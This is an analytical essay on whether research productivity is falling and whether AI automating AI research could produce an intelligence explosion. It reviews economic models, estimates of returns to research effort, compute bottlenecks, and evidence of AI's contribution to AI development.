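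One could test these explanations by changing how researchers share information without changing their number or ability. If requiring companies to disclose failed projects raised the success rate, duplication would be part of the problem, and coordination would help more than extra intelligence. Many copies of one AI model might even make duplication worse, because their guesses would be highly correlated.

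The average researcher may also have become less able as research drew in more people. According to Fort and colleagues, Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that this kind of decline is temporary. Bloom and colleagues made a rough correction for it by assuming that pay for a graduate of constant ability rises one percentage point a year faster than average graduate pay. Research productivity in the whole economy then falls by 4.1% a year instead of 5.3%, so a fall in ability of that size explains only a minor part of the decline in productivity.

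### Are ideas harder to find, or growth?

Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues avoid this by studying separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth. They matched patents to US private-sector firms from 1977 onwards, including the small and non-manufacturing firms that earlier studies often missed.

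Patents per dollar of research fell among companies listed on the stock market, as others had found, but rose among all firms after adjustment for inflation. Within a firm, 10% more research spending went with about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more in the 2010s. Both increases are below 10%, so a firm's returns still diminish as it spends more, but less than they used to.

The link between patents and growth didn't weaken either. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. But the part of growth not predicted by firms' own patents fell after the early 2000s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may benefit less from each other's ideas than they once did, perhaps because large companies can keep rivals from using them. A writer in Asterisk similarly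 suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

These are correlations, and patents cover only some ideas. The two sets of results are also more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. A firm with 100 patents needs ten new ones to increase its stock of patents by 10%, and a firm with 200 needs twenty. Patents per dollar can therefore rise while each percentage point of growth takes more research. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the flow of new patents, not the growth rate of the stock.

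Their explanation works better for the whole economy than for individual technologies. Market power can hold down sales growth, but it can't easily explain why doubling chip density now takes 18 times as many researchers. Tracking particular inventions from firm to firm would show whether ideas now spread more slowly. If they do, better researchers would produce more inventions, but living standards would rise only as fast as other firms could use those inventions.

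### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk approached the question through citations in 2023, with data on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They wanted to know whether new work replaces what came before or builds on it. Their index for a paper is

(a − b)/(a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, the index is 0.4. A score of 1 means that later authors ignored everything the paper was based on. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score fell by more than 90% in every broad field of science, although the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

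In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues concluded that errors in the data had produced the decline. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, b and c are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Records without references are more common among older papers, and their shrinking share lowers the average score over time. Holst and colleagues found that most of the original documents did contain references. Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a substantial decline remains when they exclude every work without recorded references.

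Other critics pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which raises b and c even if science hasn't changed. For patents, Jeffrey Macher and colleagues found that much of the decline came from leaving out citations to patents granted before 1976. Complete reference lists for a random sample of old papers would settle part of the dispute.

Even a real decline would be weak evidence about the cost of discovery, because work that builds on earlier results can be just as valuable. For example, Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons has a negative score, yet it was part of the work for which Kohn won a Nobel Prize.

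### Have AI tools raised output per researcher?

Most of the recent evidence consists of paper counts. In December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported on 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Scientists who began writing with language models then produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on field and background. But among papers written with these models, more complex prose was associated with lower quality, the reverse of the usual pattern. The study detected AI use from the text, so it mainly shows that writing became quicker.

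Qianyue Hao and colleagues studied 41 million papers in the natural sciences, including many that used older kinds of machine learning. In January 2026 they reported that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. The AI papers covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Ambitious and well-funded scientists may adopt new tools first, so the comparison probably exaggerates the tools' effect. The narrower range is consistent with the worry that AI will concentrate effort on the same candidates.

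Studies closer to discovery are scarce. The Innovation Growth Lab estimated in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, submitted over 40% more new structures determined by experiment. They too had chosen to use the tool. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed in a widely publicised 2024 paper that an AI tool had increased materials discovery at a large company by 44% and patent applications by 39%. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

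Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the rate of improvement in something like crop yields or survival for a given amount of research effort, and none of these studies measures that. Even if every extra paper in the study by Kusumegi and colleagues were a real advance, a one-time gain of 24% to 89% would offset only about 4 to 12 years of decline in research productivity at the economy-wide rate.

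## Do the returns hold when the thing sought is a better searcher?

A one-time gain in research productivity fades as a field gets harder. The outcome could be different if researchers discover a better researcher, which can then help find the next improvement. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

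Even if every machine can design a better one, improvement can still level off. Suppose the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the original. Whether improvement levels off depends on how much each gain in intelligence helps in finding the next one, and how much harder the next one is to find.

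Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with a nuclear reactor. Each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons per neutron, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. In the first reactor, in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Without the delay before some of the neutrons appeared, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of an intelligence explosion would likewise depend on how long each round of improvement takes, as well as how much it gains.

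Yudkowsky set out three views of k for AI. In the first, returns are logarithmic and k is far below 1. An AI that puts a million units of work into improving itself gains the natural log of 1,000,000, or about 13.8 units, and adding those to its next effort raises the gain by only about 0.00001. He attributed a middle view, with k slightly above 1, to Robin Hanson. On this view, people already reinvest their discoveries, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially as a result, so AI might speed up growth only gradually.

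Yudkowsky expected k to be well above 1. He argued that people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers but have never used them to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could run on more hardware and rewrite its own algorithms. He also pointed to the fossil record. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, each step in human brain evolution should have taken much longer than the one before, but brain size grew at a steady or slightly rising rate.

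Selection for intelligence may have become stronger over that time, so the later steps could have required more selection without taking more years. Yudkowsky replied that each new mutation must still have brought a sizeable advantage, because mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread. That is true of advantages in survival and reproduction, but a small gain in intelligence could have brought a large reproductive advantage if people competed mainly with each other, as he conceded for runaway sexual selection. Brain size is also only a rough guide to intelligence, so the fossils are weak evidence about what an AI would gain from redesigning itself.

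### Does a gain in intelligence pay for itself?

*The structure of exploration and exploitation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what evidence there is that the benefit of an increase in intelligence outweighs the computation and time needed to find it. The post accepts that intelligence has advantages over evolution. An intelligent searcher has goals, thinks ahead, runs experiments, copies other people's solutions, and can reach designs that evolution can't reach by small steps. But the post argues that both intelligence and evolution depend on luck for genuinely new ideas. It compares intelligence to a searchlight and doubts that each brighter light would reach far enough to make up for the growing distance between discoveries.

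The post also cites research on groups that share information while working on a complex problem. Groups with efficient networks do better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon works on the same solution. A population of identical AI researchers might have the same weakness.

One commenter replied that many algorithms beat simple hill climbing, which repeatedly makes small improvements, but didn't know by how much. Another cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that machines were evolving about ten million times faster than living things had. That speed doesn't answer the challenge, because machines could improve quickly if people kept putting more work into them, and each further improvement might still take more work than it saves. The author answered that the crucial question was how large intelligence's advantage was, and asked whether it was large enough to put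 the chance of an intelligence explosion above 1%.

This reinvestment loop sustains itself only if searchers improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements. Neither the post nor the replies contain measurements of either rate.

### The cost of repeating evolution's search

Evolution found human intelligence, so repeating its search gives a rough upper limit on the computation needed to reach that level. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries had performed about 10^41 operations. A million chips that each did 10^15 operations a second would take about three trillion years to perform that many operations.

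An engineer should need far less computation than evolution did, because evolution loses most beneficial mutations before they can spread. By Yudkowsky's figures, a mutation that gives its carrier a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading, so it has to arise about 17 times on average before it does. It then takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. An engineer can adopt a 3% improvement as soon as she finds it. She can also plan a design that is useless until it is complete, such as a freely rotating wheel, which evolution has almost never produced. The estimate for evolution therefore sets no lower limit on what an engineer needs. Language models already match people at many tasks after far less computation, though they had human writing to learn from.

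Even the upper limit could be too low. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which animals competed, which could be large, and it assumes that evolution wasn't unusually lucky. Intelligent beings can only find themselves on planets where evolution produced them, so we can infer little from our existence about how often the search succeeds. If it succeeds on one suitable planet in a million, repeating it would take a million such searches on average. And however much computation it took to reach human intelligence, the next improvement could take more or less.

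### A model of the loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), ask what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software with a fixed stock of computers. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

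The general model resembles the one that Bloom and colleagues used for the economy. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed stock of computers can do with it, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = θ·R^L·A^(−B),

where θ is a constant, L is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and B, like β in the economic model, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

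If AI does all the research, doubling A doubles R, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(L − B). Each doubling takes 2^(B − L) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if L exceeds B, that is, if r = L/B exceeds 1. The table uses L = 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| B | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
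| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 8.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. At r = 1.2 the equation implies infinite progress after seven and a half years, which physical limits would prevent. But over the first few doublings, progress is much the same whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1.

The starting speed can matter more. Eth and Davidson think software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that millions of AI researchers could cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month, with r at 0.7 and no duplication, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

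A high r has this effect only if the product can do the research. Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips imply an r of about 5, but people still had to design the chips, so the growth in research effort limited the pace of progress. Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, adds that self-improvement has to be the fastest route. If an AI could improve faster by earning money and buying what it needs from others, its progress would depend on the wider economy.

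### Estimates of r

When A and R both grow at steady rates, the effects of effort and of harder problems must cancel out. L times the growth rate of R then equals B times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of A divided by that of R. If software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles, r is 1.

Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated r for several kinds of software. The table gives their central estimates, as reported by Eth and Davidson.

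| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play video games from less data | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability | 3.5 |

The estimate for image recognition has a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4, assuming that the number of researchers in the field is the right measure of effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains why that assumption is doubtful. For chess, one could count only the people who work on the best programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group often grows much faster, which gives a lower r. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may also have come from faster computers.

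Statistical tests can't show which measure of effort is best. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure fits the data significantly better than assuming effort has no effect. Effort surely has some effect, but when effort and software both rise smoothly, almost anything else that rises smoothly fits just as well.

For language models, even the rate of progress is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. If research effort roughly triples every year, as the paper assumes, each estimate implies a different r.

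| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4 after raising the estimates from other fields to allow for improvements made after the initial training and for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had made past progress with a growing supply of computers. Each adjustment could change r by a factor of about two, and all are largely guesses. The final range shows that an explosion is possible, but provides little evidence of whether r is above or below 1.

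### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI companies use much of their research computing for experiments. If AI multiplied the amount of thinking a thousandfold while the number of computers stayed fixed, researchers might have far more ideas than they could test. How much this would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. The table assumes that thinking and experiments start out equally important and that only thinking increases.

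| σ | Research output with 10 times the thinking | Research output with 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of thinking can raise. At σ = 0, extra thinking is useless without more experiments. If σ is above 1, thinking can eventually replace experiments almost entirely.

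Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for leading AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In their main model, thinking and computing are good substitutes. In the other, which allows for the growing size of experiments on the largest AI models, σ is close to zero, meaning that they can hardly substitute for each other. Suppose a company triples its computing power while the largest AI models also come to need three times as much computation. In the main model, its computing for research has tripled. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the largest AI models, the company can run no more of them than before.

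The dispute is therefore partly about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Scaling laws and rules for transferring settings from small models suggest that they often can. Eth and Davidson add that better software lets each experiment use less computing, and that AI researchers could catch design errors, choose more informative experiments, stop them as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing, such as better prompts. But if such savings had always been easy, companies would have less reason to spend so much on experiments now. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates of σ inconclusive. Randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing would give better data, but it would be expensive.

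A fixed supply of computers could also reduce what better algorithms achieve. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, as the estimates for initial training reflect. Some advances may help only when developers have enough computing to use them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI's capability is

C = min(A, T)·T,

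where T is the computing used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do nothing until T grows. Researchers may have found so many algorithms of this kind only because they expected to have more computers each year. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that help at the current scale, but nobody knows how many of those remain.

Training takes time as well. If every new model needs three months of training, there can be only four generations a year, however quickly AI researchers think. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, developers could train in a third of the time with ten times as much effective computation. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would delay an explosion but probably not prevent it. Their conclusion requires each run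 to be shorter than the last without giving up too much of the improvement.

### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

The r model treats doubling the number of AI researchers as equivalent to doubling their productivity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it can do on those tasks per unit of computing.

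An explosion requires both to improve quickly. Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can then rise to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what people would produce alone. Here σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half the tasks raises output at most sixfold, and automating 90% raises it at most about 370-fold. If AI gains new abilities without becoming more efficient, it has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, so research soon stops speeding up.

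Tadepalli estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. For capability, he uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This length has doubled every four to seven months. He estimates the return at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew values from across the uncertainty.

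Tadepalli counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, leaves out the limits that experiments and training might impose, and assumes that past trends in capability continue, so the 49% isn't a complete forecast. His result is more useful for showing what to measure. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

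### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computers. They multiply r by the effect of better algorithms on AI capability and by the effect of capability on research output. The feedback loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

They assume r is 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points must then double research output, so each point must raise output by at least 15%.

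The actual gain seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Faster engineering also raises research output by a smaller factor, because research needs computing too.

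They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. The conclusion depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as in the highest estimate, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% gain. But if productivity rose twofold rather than fourfold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain per point is only about 4%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight, research output has been rising by about 19% per point.

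METR (2026), a note on the paper by two of its authors, says that a rapid and extended acceleration can't be ruled out. It describes the effect of greater capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the loop. A speed-up alone wouldn't show that the loop is self-sustaining, since AI companies are also adding staff and computers.

### What AI has contributed to AI research

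Most of the evidence on that effect comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also reported that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

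Code is only one part of research, so an engineer can merge eight times as many lines without making eight times as many discoveries. The comparison of decisions is closer to what the loop requires, because choosing experiments well saves computing as well as labour. But winning 64% of comparisons could reflect many small improvements or a few large ones, so the figure can't be converted into a gain in research output.

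OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, enough to pay for four hours of a person's work at $150 an hour. Companies presumably spend this much because they expect a return, but the chart doesn't show how much research the money produced.

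A public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, measures output more directly. In it, 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or about $2,500 of labour, most of it spent on ideas that fail, though it called the estimate very uncertain. According to The Decoder, METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on the same task, starting from a version that people had already improved many times. At the human rate, $10,000 would pay for a speed-up of about 4%. AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

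Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. The robot can pick very quickly at first and then stop, so its early speed is a poor guide to how much it will pick in total. A more capable model reaches higher, but the loop continues only if the apples it can now reach help people or AI build a model that reaches higher still.

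Progress can also stall when AI improves only one part of training. Suppose two processes each take half of the computation, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that process, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, especially in work that is easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster. To test whether a spurt can sustain itself, they propose randomised trials that measure how much each further gain in AI capability adds to research output.
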